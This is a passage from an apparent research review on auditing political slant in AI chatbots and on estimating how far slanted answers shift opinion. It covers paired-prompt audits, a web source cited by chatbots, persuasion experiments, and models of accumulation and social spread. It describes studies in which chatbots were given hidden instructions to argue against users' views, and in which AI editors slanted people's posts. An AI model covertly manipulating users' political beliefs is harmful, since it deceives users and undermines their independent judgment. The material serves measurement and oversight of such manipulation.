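The published figures are somewhat reassuring. If Anthropic's 0.51% is a raw tally, its classifier can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.51% of the conversations that don't belong in the category, or the tally would be higher. The 0.01% for voting advice is more easily distorted, since one false alarm in every 20,000 conversations would account for half of it.

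### Testing answers for slant

Anthropic advises against relying on the same software to judge whether each logged answer was slanted. The published accuracy figures come from questions about topics, and nobody in that work had validated the tool on questions about the model's own behaviour. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small, and its descriptions tend to be uncharitable. It may, for example, call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". An explicit "nothing notable" option helps, but the results would still not measure slant.

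In a paired-prompt test, an auditor sends a chatbot two requests that differ only in political side, such as one for an essay in favour of a basic income and one for an essay against it. The auditor compares the replies for length, quality of argument, caveats and refusals. If the essay in favour is fluent and the essay against opens with three warnings, the model treats the two sides differently. The auditor must match the pairs carefully, because the evidence for two positions is often unequal, and a model that reflects the evidence will look slanted if the auditor expects symmetrical replies.

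Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so auditors need to run each prompt many times. An auditor needs about 4,900 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model favours one side in 52% of its replies, rather than the 50% expected of a balanced model. Collecting that many replies is much easier than recruiting as many people for a survey. Auditors also need to repeat the test over time, since a provider can change its model or system prompt on any day.

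Velez and colleagues argue that outside audits could detect covert persuasion, because it has to show up in what the chatbot writes. That is right in principle, but their own chatbot's persuasion would have been hard to detect. The chatbot opposed each user's view on basic income, so an auditor who posed as equal numbers of supporters and opponents and averaged the results would have found roughly no slant. The auditor would have to score the replies to each group separately. The chatbot also raised basic income only when a conversation offered an opening, which a short list of direct political questions wouldn't test.

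Replaying real conversations is better. Velez and colleagues fed participants' earlier conversations to the chatbot with its persuasive instruction on and recorded how often it would have argued its side. The third of participants whose replayed conversations drew the most persuasion later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third whose conversations drew the least. A provider could automatically run the same test on every new version to measure slant on what users really ask.

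### Who rates neutrality

Few of the alarming numbers from independent audits in 2026 measure slant alone. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. Because an answer can fail on any of the three grounds, the 90% could include many balanced answers that cited a poor source, so it can't serve as the slant rate in an exposure estimate.

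States United's *AI and Elections* looked at sources and completeness. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its responses and Google's AI did so in 55.6%, while Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) also examined gaps between languages, which an English-only audit would miss. Vivek (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that six chatbots handled political questions very differently and that some had clearer slants than others. A slant rate measured on one chatbot therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

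Providers also audit their own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures political bias in its models and says that users should get comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses. A provider can run far more tests than an outsider, and can run them before release. But it also chooses the prompts, the graders and the definition of balance, and it has an interest in a good result.

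Members of the public also disagree about slant, so their average rating depends on who is on the panel. Suppose left-leaning raters place a reply 0.2 points to the right of neutral, and right-leaning raters place the same reply 0.4 points to the left. A panel split evenly between them gives an average of 0.1 points to the left, while a panel with two left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one gives exactly zero. Whoever recruits the panel therefore in effect chooses the result, and reporting each group's ratings separately at least makes that choice visible. Having the same raters judge two systems is better still, because any lean they bring to both largely cancels in the comparison.

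Ordinary users are also poor at detecting slant. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it 0.12 SD more biased than the comparison group rated theirs. By the 16/*d*² rule, an auditor would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Experts might be better at spotting a missing argument or a loaded term, but they have political views too, and Fisher and colleagues' objection that the midpoint is itself a position applies equally to them.

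### The Ballot Brief

Chatbots that search the web can also pass on slant and errors from their sources. An October Washington Post report, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), traces one such source, a site called the Ballot Brief. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at the video platform Rumble, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for the site, which he hoped chatbots would use. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

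The Post worked with the data firm Promptwatch to test chatbots from six companies. It asked each for a guide to every race, and the candidates' views on the biggest issues, for addresses in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. This covers the whole country well, but it uses a single wording, and asking for every race probably favours sites that list them all. The 22% is the citation rate for that request, and the rate may be quite different for someone who asks where to vote or what a senator thinks about tariffs.

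The results also changed fast. After the Post showed its findings to OpenAI, ChatGPT's rate fell to 4% in a second round of tests. The cause isn't clear. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but at about the same time the established site Ballotpedia stopped blocking ChatGPT, which it had been doing because of faulty security settings. Claude relied on established non-profit guides in the first round but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. An exposure estimate based on the September figures would have been wrong for both chatbots by the end of October.

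There is good evidence that the site spread mistakes. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this to the Post. The evidence of slant is much weaker. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) infers a possible rightward skew from Ezrick's time at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. Ezrick's background is a reason to compare the site's profiles of Democrats and Republicans, but it doesn't show that they differ. Ezrick told the Post that he strives for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after seeing the newspaper's review.

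He said his own data showed that Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days. Even if every reference was part of an answer to a user, the figure doesn't show how many people received those answers, how many noticed the source, or how many answers would have been different without the site.

### What a provider's logs leave out

Someone who uses ChatGPT at work and Claude at home appears in two companies' logs, and neither company can tell that the other's user is the same person. If one chatbot reaches 40% of adults and another reaches 30%, together they reach between 40% and 70%, depending on the overlap. The overlap also affects how strongly people are influenced, since someone who meets the same slant in two systems may take it for independent confirmation. Only a survey that asks people about all the systems they use, or a panel that records their use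 with permission, can measure the overlap.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, may leave no central log. Coverage is partial even within one company. The 2026 pilot left out Claude's team and enterprise accounts and all use of Claude through other companies' apps, so conversations in a voter-information app built on Claude would not be counted.

People also read AI text outside chatbots, such as in search summaries and in posts that friends polished with a model. When a chatbot drafts a post, its log records one user and one conversation, even if thousands of people read the post.

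The largest gap in exposure logs is that they record that a reply appeared on a screen, but not whether the person read past the first line, believed it, or had already decided how to vote. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Some of them will have checked a polling place and others will have copied a list of names onto a ballot, but both count as the same exposure unless someone measures how each use affected the person's beliefs.

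## Estimating the effect of single and repeated conversations

A provider that knows how many people received slanted answers still has to find out how much those answers changed their beliefs. Randomized experiments can measure this, but most cover only one conversation and measure beliefs a few minutes after it ends. To apply the results to a whole population over months, the provider also needs to know how often such conversations happen in ordinary use and how the effects of successive conversations combine.

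### Conversations meant to persuade

The biggest effects come from chatbots instructed to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved participants 11.8 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

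Reading an AI's message also persuades people, though less than talking with the AI does. A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The message therefore had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect, which matters because many people read AI summaries without ever chatting with an AI about politics.

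A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. In the first two studies, the AI moved views by an average of about 13.9 points on the 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. In a third study, professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

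Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human typing speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the 13.9 points to a slanted assistant in ordinary use, since a slanted sentence or two in an answer about something else contains far fewer claims.

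### Ordinary answers with a slant

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation much closer to everyday use. Its 1,912 US participants read short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read a GPT-4o summary that was either the default or deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

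Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal framing moved readers 0.28 SD in the liberal direction, and the conservative framing moved them 0.13 SD in the conservative direction. The default summaries, written without any instruction to persuade, therefore had about half the effect of those written with a liberal framing.

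The evidence for the default summaries is fairly thin, however. Shu and colleagues found no detectable effect when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Splitting a sample makes effects harder to detect, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect in each group. The experiment also can't show which of the two texts is closer to neutral.

The researchers also chose events that few people know much about. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell, the senior author, said that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), he said the effects "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts, but he told Dolan that this needs further research. It does, because everyone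 in the experiment read the summaries once and answered straight afterwards. Multiplying 0.14 SD by the number of history questions a person asks in a year would therefore have no basis in the data.

Estimating effects from transcripts alone would be much cheaper than surveying people. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on matters such as investing or loneliness, and gave the model a hidden aim in some conversations. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion to the transcripts. The tactics these methods detected did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

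Language models did somewhat better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the belief change directly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted shifts that were too large and others shifts that were too small, which is a worse problem for estimating a population total because errors in one direction don't cancel over many conversations.

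### Receiving and accepting a message

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. They argue that survey experiments skip the first step, because researchers pay people to have the persuasive conversation. The population's average shift is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each.

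Two survey experiments with 10,417 participants found that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive once people were chatting or watching. In the first experiment, both formats raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to get people to receive the message. An advertisement on YouTube cost about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents a view. For the effect of one view outside a survey, they assumed 0.05 percentage points, which gives $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter. For the chatbot, they tried three ways of recruiting people and assumed a lasting effect of 5 points each time:

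| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

These figures make chatbots look cheaper only because the calculation discounts the videos' effect by 99% and doesn't discount the chatbot's at all. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would survive outside a survey, and used the lowest answer, 1%, instead of the median, 14%. They describe the calculation as a way of setting bounds and acknowledge that it may favor the chatbot. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the same discount applied to both methods, whatever its size, advertisements would be about 48 times cheaper than the cheapest chatbot conversation, since a view costs 5 cents and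 a conversation $2.39.

Models have become more persuasive since then. In the 2026 comparison with campaign advertisements, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support on the tuition question by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. This advantage of about two to one is considerable but small compared with a 48-fold difference in cost.

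A provider that slants its own chatbot doesn't face these costs, though, because its users come to it unprompted and adding a sentence to an answer costs almost nothing. But most users are asking about something other than the subject on which the provider wants to influence them. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week experiment to test how much influence a provider could have under these conditions.

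### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and got 3,160 regular users of their chatbot, fewer than one in 1,500 of those invited. The chatbot had web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and people who already used AI could transfer their preferences to it. Everyone used it for four weeks before the experiment began so that it would be familiar.

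The researchers then randomly divided the users into three groups. For 1,422 users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of a basic income when an opportunity arose. Another 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Users in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

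Getting the message to participants was harder than the researchers expected. After five weeks, basic income had come up with only a third of the people in the covert group, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs, money and automation. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested conversations about the economy on the home page. Those changes brought the share to 60% by the end of the study. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

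The main results, in SD toward the side the chatbot argued, were:

| What the estimate covers | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert chatbot, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.069 |
| The same, for people with whom the chatbot argued its side | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

The estimate of 0.034 is only just distinguishable from zero. It meets the usual standard for statistical significance because Velez and colleagues preregistered a test for movement in one direction only. In a two-sided test, it would be right at the threshold.

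The second row corrects for people who never encountered the argument. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives 0.067, and the unrounded figures give 0.068. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't have such a conversation. Sometimes the chatbot mentioned basic income without clearly taking the assigned side, and if those mentions also shifted people's views, 0.068 is too high.

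This figure helps explain the tenfold gap between the covert chatbot and the overt conversation. If limited reception were the whole explanation, the people reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD. They moved by 0.068 SD, less than a fifth as much. Limited reception therefore cuts the effect roughly in half, and weaker acceptance cuts it by a further factor of five.

The two models behind the chatbot were able to persuade people in a separate test with 1,000 participants, where they moved views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation. But the covert arguments were much shorter. Sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an overt one. The comparison also favours the overt conversation because participants answered immediately after it, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old when they answered.

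People in the covert group were also 0.113 SD less willing to keep using the chatbot than those with the unmodified version, and less willing by the same amount to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation could drive a provider's customers away, though the covert group didn't send detectably fewer messages and trusted the chatbot about as much. The weekly payments probably hid some of the effect, since $4 a week gave participants a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have.

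### How repeated doses add up

Suppose one week of exposure shifts average opinion by *d*, and the exposure continues for *n* weeks. There are three simple rules for estimating the total shift.

With simple addition, every week counts in full:

total = *n* × *d*

With addition and decay, only a share *r* of the existing effect survives each week. The latest dose counts in full, the one before it counts *r*, the one before that *r*², and so on:

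total = *d* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

As the weeks go by, this approaches a plateau of *d* / (1 − *r*), where each new dose only replaces what has faded.

With saturation, there is a ceiling *M* on how far the argument can move people, and every dose closes the same fraction of the remaining distance:

total = *M* × [1 − (1 − *d*/*M*)ⁿ]

If most people either accept an argument the first time they hear it or never do, the total effect is close to its maximum after very few conversations.

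A side test by Velez and colleagues gives an estimate of the decay. It compared a favourable account of social media with a balanced one, and participants were paid to discuss the subject with the chatbot over about a week in July 2026. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, or 60% of the original. If the effect fades at a constant rate, the share remaining after each week, *r*, is the cube root of 0.60, or about 0.844. Half of the effect would then be gone after about four weeks. With repeated weekly doses, the total effect would plateau at 1 / (1 − 0.844), or 6.4 times the effect of one dose. After eight weeks it would reach 4.8 times, about three-quarters of the plateau.

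The later surveys fit this curve reasonably well. The difference stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from five to eight weeks after the first measurement, then fell to about 0.03 SD at nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The curve gives 0.07 at five weeks and 0.04 at nine. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so many other curves would fit too. The uncertainty in the first three weeks' decline alone allows for a half-life as short as about a week, which would put the plateau at about two doses, or for no decay at all.

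Other experiments give similar half-lives over the first month or so. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which implies a half-life of about three weeks. The half-life also depends on the outcome measure. In the 2025 chatbot study by Chen and colleagues, the effect on the average of three immigration questions fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points in five weeks, a half-life of about six weeks. In the same people over the same period, the effect on support for the tuition policy alone fell from 13 points to 5, which implies a half-life of less than four weeks.

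A constant half-life doesn't fit longer periods, however. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people who had argued with AI or human persuaders five to ten months before. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). A half-life of four weeks would have left about 0.3 points after five months and less than 0.01 after ten, and for most of the group the gap was closer to ten months. Some of the effect apparently fades within weeks and some lasts much longer.

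A small lasting effect matters more for a running total than for a single conversation, because it accumulates without leveling off. Suppose a tenth of every dose is permanent and the rest fades with a four-week half-life. After a year of weekly doses, the fading part contributes 5.8 doses and the permanent part 5.2, for a total of 11, compared with 6.4 if every dose faded completely.

The choice of rule therefore decides what the eight-week result implies for longer use. The next table extends the 0.034 SD to a year, assuming equal exposure every week:

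| Rule | After eight weeks (SD) | After a year (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.034 | 0.22 |
| Decay, half-life of four weeks | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| The same decay, a tenth of each dose permanent | 0.034 | 0.073 |
| Saturation, ceiling already reached | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The projections differ by a factor of more than six, although they all start from the same measurement.

### Why the main results don't show accumulation

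Participants in the eight-week experiment answered one question about basic income every week. If effects had built up, the gap between the covert group and the others should have widened. Instead, weekly estimates of the gap ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero. The surveys were precise enough to detect the gap that a weekly effect of 0.02 SD would have produced by the seventh week, which is 0.14 SD if the effects simply added up and about 0.09 SD if they decayed with a four-week half-life.

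More exposure didn't produce a larger effect either. The third of participants with the most predicted openings in the replay test went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. If the effects of conversations simply added up, the first group should have moved more than twice as far as the second. Decay wouldn't alter this ratio, because it shrinks everyone's total in the same proportion. But a one-SD increase in predicted openings was associated with a −0.003 SD change in the effect (confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038).

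Saturation would explain this result, since repeating an argument adds little when the first mention has already moved everyone it can. There is some evidence of a similar pattern within single conversations. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from an AI that was arguing with them. The study grouped the ratings of 84 people, of whom 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back while the AI was still arguing.

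But the flat result is weaker evidence for saturation than it looks. People in the covert group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations each. If the effects of these conversations simply added up, each one had an effect of about 0.028 SD, and the groups with the most and the fewest predicted openings should have differed by only about 0.03 SD. The experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. It rules out the possibility that each covert mention adds as much as an overt conversation, but not a slow accumulation of very small effects.

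Fast decay is another possible explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect separately for people who'd had a conversation with an opening for basic income shortly before the final survey. It was 0.122 SD for those who'd had one on the same day, 0.099 SD in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD in the previous week, compared with 0.034 SD for everyone. The effect seems to lose much of its strength within days. However, the researchers warn against reading the figures as causal, because they did this analysis after seeing the data and because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from people who don't.

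For these reasons, the four-week half-life from the side test is a poor guide to the main experiment. People in the side test were paid to discuss social media at some length, whereas people in the main experiment came across a sentence or two about basic income while asking about something else. The effect of an argument that someone has thought through may last longer than the effect of a passing remark, which nobody has measured over time.

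### Longer use, other issues and growing trust

Velez and colleagues list reasons why their estimate may overstate the effect of ordinary use. They picked an issue on which few Americans have settled views and which politicians in both parties have supported in some form, so they would expect smaller effects on views about abortion or during a heated election. They also paid people to keep chatting and added features that brought up the economy more often.

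They also list reasons why a determined company might achieve more. Their instruction was deliberately restrained to avoid suspicion. They changed only the system prompt, whereas a provider could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. Four weeks is also a short time to get used to a chatbot, compared with the years some people have spent with ChatGPT.

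This last point matters because trust may grow with use. If it does, the same argument could have more effect in the second year than in the first week, and none of the three rules accounts for that. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the experiment. The covert arguments then moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD. This is consistent with trust making people easier to persuade, but a difference of this size could well be due to chance.

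*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated use more directly. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One version of the chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had no information about them. Repeated conversations changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did. This agrees with the small effect of personalization on political persuasion in the 2025 experiments.

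These results are limited evidence about political beliefs, because Akbulut and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI and to advice, not policy, and five days is even shorter than eight weeks. Every group talked to a chatbot, so only the differences between versions come from a randomized comparison. Some of the changes over time could reflect the daily change of topic or the repetition of the questions.

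Measuring the effect on one issue also isn't enough to estimate the effect of a general slant. A model that leans the same way on taxes, housing, health care and immigration could shift a person's overall outlook through small nudges on many different questions. Saturation on one argument would not prevent this, because the next argument would be new. But a broad slant also gives auditors many more chances to detect it, as Velez and colleagues point out.

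Whether the 0.034 SD effect lasted is also unknown. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the effect was so small. A better test of accumulation would also randomize the number of persuasive conversations, for example by having some chatbots take every opportunity to persuade and others one in four. In the eight-week experiment, that number depended on what people liked to talk about.

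## Projecting effects through social networks

Experiments on chatbots measure the effect on users. The direct shift of 0.0136 SD in the invented country is therefore calculated as if the assistant had no effect on the 60 million adults who don't use it. But users talk to their families and colleagues, and some of the slant reaches people who have never opened the assistant. In these conversations, non-users probably pull users back toward the users' old views at first, but they pull less once their own views have shifted.

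Because nobody can follow millions of such exchanges, researchers estimate their combined effect with opinion-dynamics models, which describe mathematically how people's opinions change as they influence one another. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) review fourteen kinds of these models in *Opinion Dynamics*. Much of the theoretical work on AI's influence builds on two of the simplest, the DeGroot model and the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

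### Repeated averaging, with and without first opinions

In the DeGroot model, which dates from 1974, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions in the previous round:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, *n* is the number of people, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*'s opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change, and people can give some weight to their own current opinion. If everyone is connected to everyone else through some chain of attention, and opinions don't swing back and forth forever, everyone ends up with the same opinion.

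That final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinions, and each person's weight is their influence. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies how these weights depend on the network. In one of its examples, the first of three people splits her attention equally between the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Their influence weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If they start at 0, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale, they all end at 40, although their initial average was 50. A network can move average opinion without any AI, so a projection of AI influence has to subtract that movement.

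Real populations rarely end in complete agreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen kept the averaging but let people stay attached to their first opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *L*ᵢ × [*w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)] + (1 − *L*ᵢ) × *x*ᵢ(0)

Here *L*ᵢ is the weight that person *i* places on social input, from 0 to 1, and *x*ᵢ(0) is their initial opinion. Someone with *L* = 0 never changes their mind. If everyone has *L* = 1, the equation reduces to the DeGroot model.

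### A source that everyone hears and nobody can move

Now add an AI system whose position, *A*, stays the same whatever anyone tells it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone has the same *L*, the AI supplies a share *a* of everyone's social input, and other people supply the rest. Suppose also that no person is more influential than another. The average opinion *x̄* then follows one equation:

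*x̄*(*t*+1) = *L* × [*aA* + (1 − *a*) × *x̄*(*t*)] + (1 − *L*) × *x̄*(0)

In the long run the average stops changing. Setting *x̄*(*t*+1) equal to *x̄*(*t*) and solving gives a weighted average of the AI's position and people's first opinions, in which the AI's weight is:

*La* / (1 − *L*(1 − *a*))

The table shows the result when the AI supplies 5% of social input (*a* = 0.05).

| Weight on social input (*L*) | AI's weight after one round | AI's long-run weight |
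|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 4.75% | 49% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 100% |

A long-run weight of 31% means average opinion moves 31% of the way from its starting point to the AI's position. The calculation has the same form as the one for repeated doses that decay. Each round adds a shift proportional to *La*, and a share *L*(1 − *a*) of the accumulated shift carries over to the next round. Conversation slows the decay because people keep reminding one another of what the AI told them.

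From the top of the table to the bottom, the AI's weight after one round only doubles, while its long-run weight rises about twentyfold. A researcher who knew only that *L* was between 0.85 and 0.95 could narrow the long-run weight only to between 22% and 49%. *L* is hard to measure because estimating it requires people's initial opinions, a map of who listens to whom, and repeated readings of everyone's views. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) notes that researchers typically have only a few readings per person, often in coarse categories such as for, against and neutral. Friends also resemble each other for reasons other than influence, such as living in the same town or reading the same news. A statistical fit that mistakes this resemblance for influence would overstate *L*.

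The 100% in the last row also depends on the AI being the only source whose position never changes. Parties, churches and newspapers also hold fairly steady positions. If such sources supply another 20% of social input, the AI's long-run weight falls from 100% to 20% at *L* = 1, and from 31% to 14% at *L* = 0.9.

The projected long-run effect can also take a long time to appear. At *L* = 1, average opinion takes about 14 rounds to move halfway to the AI's position and 45 to move 90% of the way. The model doesn't define how long a round is. If people discuss a subject once a month, 45 rounds take nearly four years. For a subject they rarely discuss, such as a basic income, the projection may never become relevant.

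### What a comparison of users and non-users misses

In the invented country, only 40% of adults use the assistant. Suppose they mix freely with the other 60%, both groups started with the same average opinion, and users end up 0.034 SD further toward a basic income than non-users. Multiplying this gap by the share of users gives 0.0136 SD, as before, but this understates the population's average shift because non-users have also moved, after listening to a population whose average opinion has shifted.

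Call that average shift *m*. Non-users have moved by *Lm*, and users by *Lm* + 0.034, so:

*m* = *Lm* + 0.4 × 0.034

*m* = 0.0136 / (1 − *L*)

The average shift is 0.027 SD if *L* is 0.5 and 0.136 SD if *L* is 0.9. When *L* is 0.9, multiplying the gap by the share of users gives only a tenth of this shift, because both groups share most of it and the shared part cancels when a researcher subtracts one group from the other.

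A small experiment has a related weakness. Its participants are scattered among millions of people who don't have the slanted chatbot and who keep pulling them back. With *a* = 0.05 and *L* = 0.9, one isolated user would settle 4.5% of the way to the AI's position. If everyone used the same chatbot, that person would settle 31% of the way, because their friends would have moved too. The experiment by Velez and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of amplification if it exists, though that doesn't justify multiplying their results by seven.

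### When averaging leads a crowd to the truth

When a question has a correct answer, such as how a basic income affected employment in a particular trial, repeated averaging can work very well because independent mistakes cancel. Golub and Jackson proved that a growing population of people who follow the DeGroot model converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero.

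The theorem assumes that each person starts with one noisy estimate, that these estimates are correct on average with independent errors, and that none is arbitrarily precise. It also assumes that people keep the same weights throughout and don't notice when they hear the same information twice by different routes. The result describes a limit as the population grows, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy in any particular town or country.

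If everyone splits their attention equally among their friends, and friendship is mutual, a person's influence is their number of friends divided by the sum of everyone's numbers of friends. The most popular person in a large country therefore has negligible influence. But the theorem rules out accuracy if, however large the population becomes, everyone gives at least some minimum share of their attention to the same small group, such as a single chatbot that the whole country consults.

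Suppose a million people estimate a quantity, and their errors are independent and typically 10 points. A simple average of their estimates would be off by about 0.01 points. If an AI with a long-run weight of 31% is 2 points too high, it moves the average by 0.62 points, about sixty times as much, and adding more people doesn't reduce that shift.

Large influence isn't harmful if the AI is right. If its error were 0.001 points instead of 2, the population would do better to listen to it. But the population loses the protection of independent errors, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of one source. The theorem also doesn't apply to whether a country *should* have a basic income, where there may be no true value for the crowd to converge on.

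### Editing what people write to one another

An AI can enter these models without talking to anyone about politics. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* considers systems that rewrite people's posts or explain them to readers. It first tests nine language models from five families by asking them to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. Automated classifiers then scored the text before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

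All the models introduced slants. A version of Google's Gemma made posts more favourable to every topic in the post-improvement test except atheism. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to make other people's posts more negative. An audit that only asks a model for its opinions could therefore get even the direction of its slant wrong.

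The mathematical part changes one term in the Friedkin-Johnsen equation. Instead of hearing a friend's real opinion *x*, people perceive an edited version, and in the simplest case the editing pulls every opinion part of the way toward a point *ν* that the AI treats as neutral:

perceived opinion = (1 − *a*) × *x* + *a* × *ν*

The paper uses different letters, but *a* plays the same role as the AI's share of social input. An editor that pulls every post 5% of the way toward *ν* has the same long-run weight as a chatbot at *ν* that supplies 5% of what people hear. The paper calls such an editor an "invisible neighbor".

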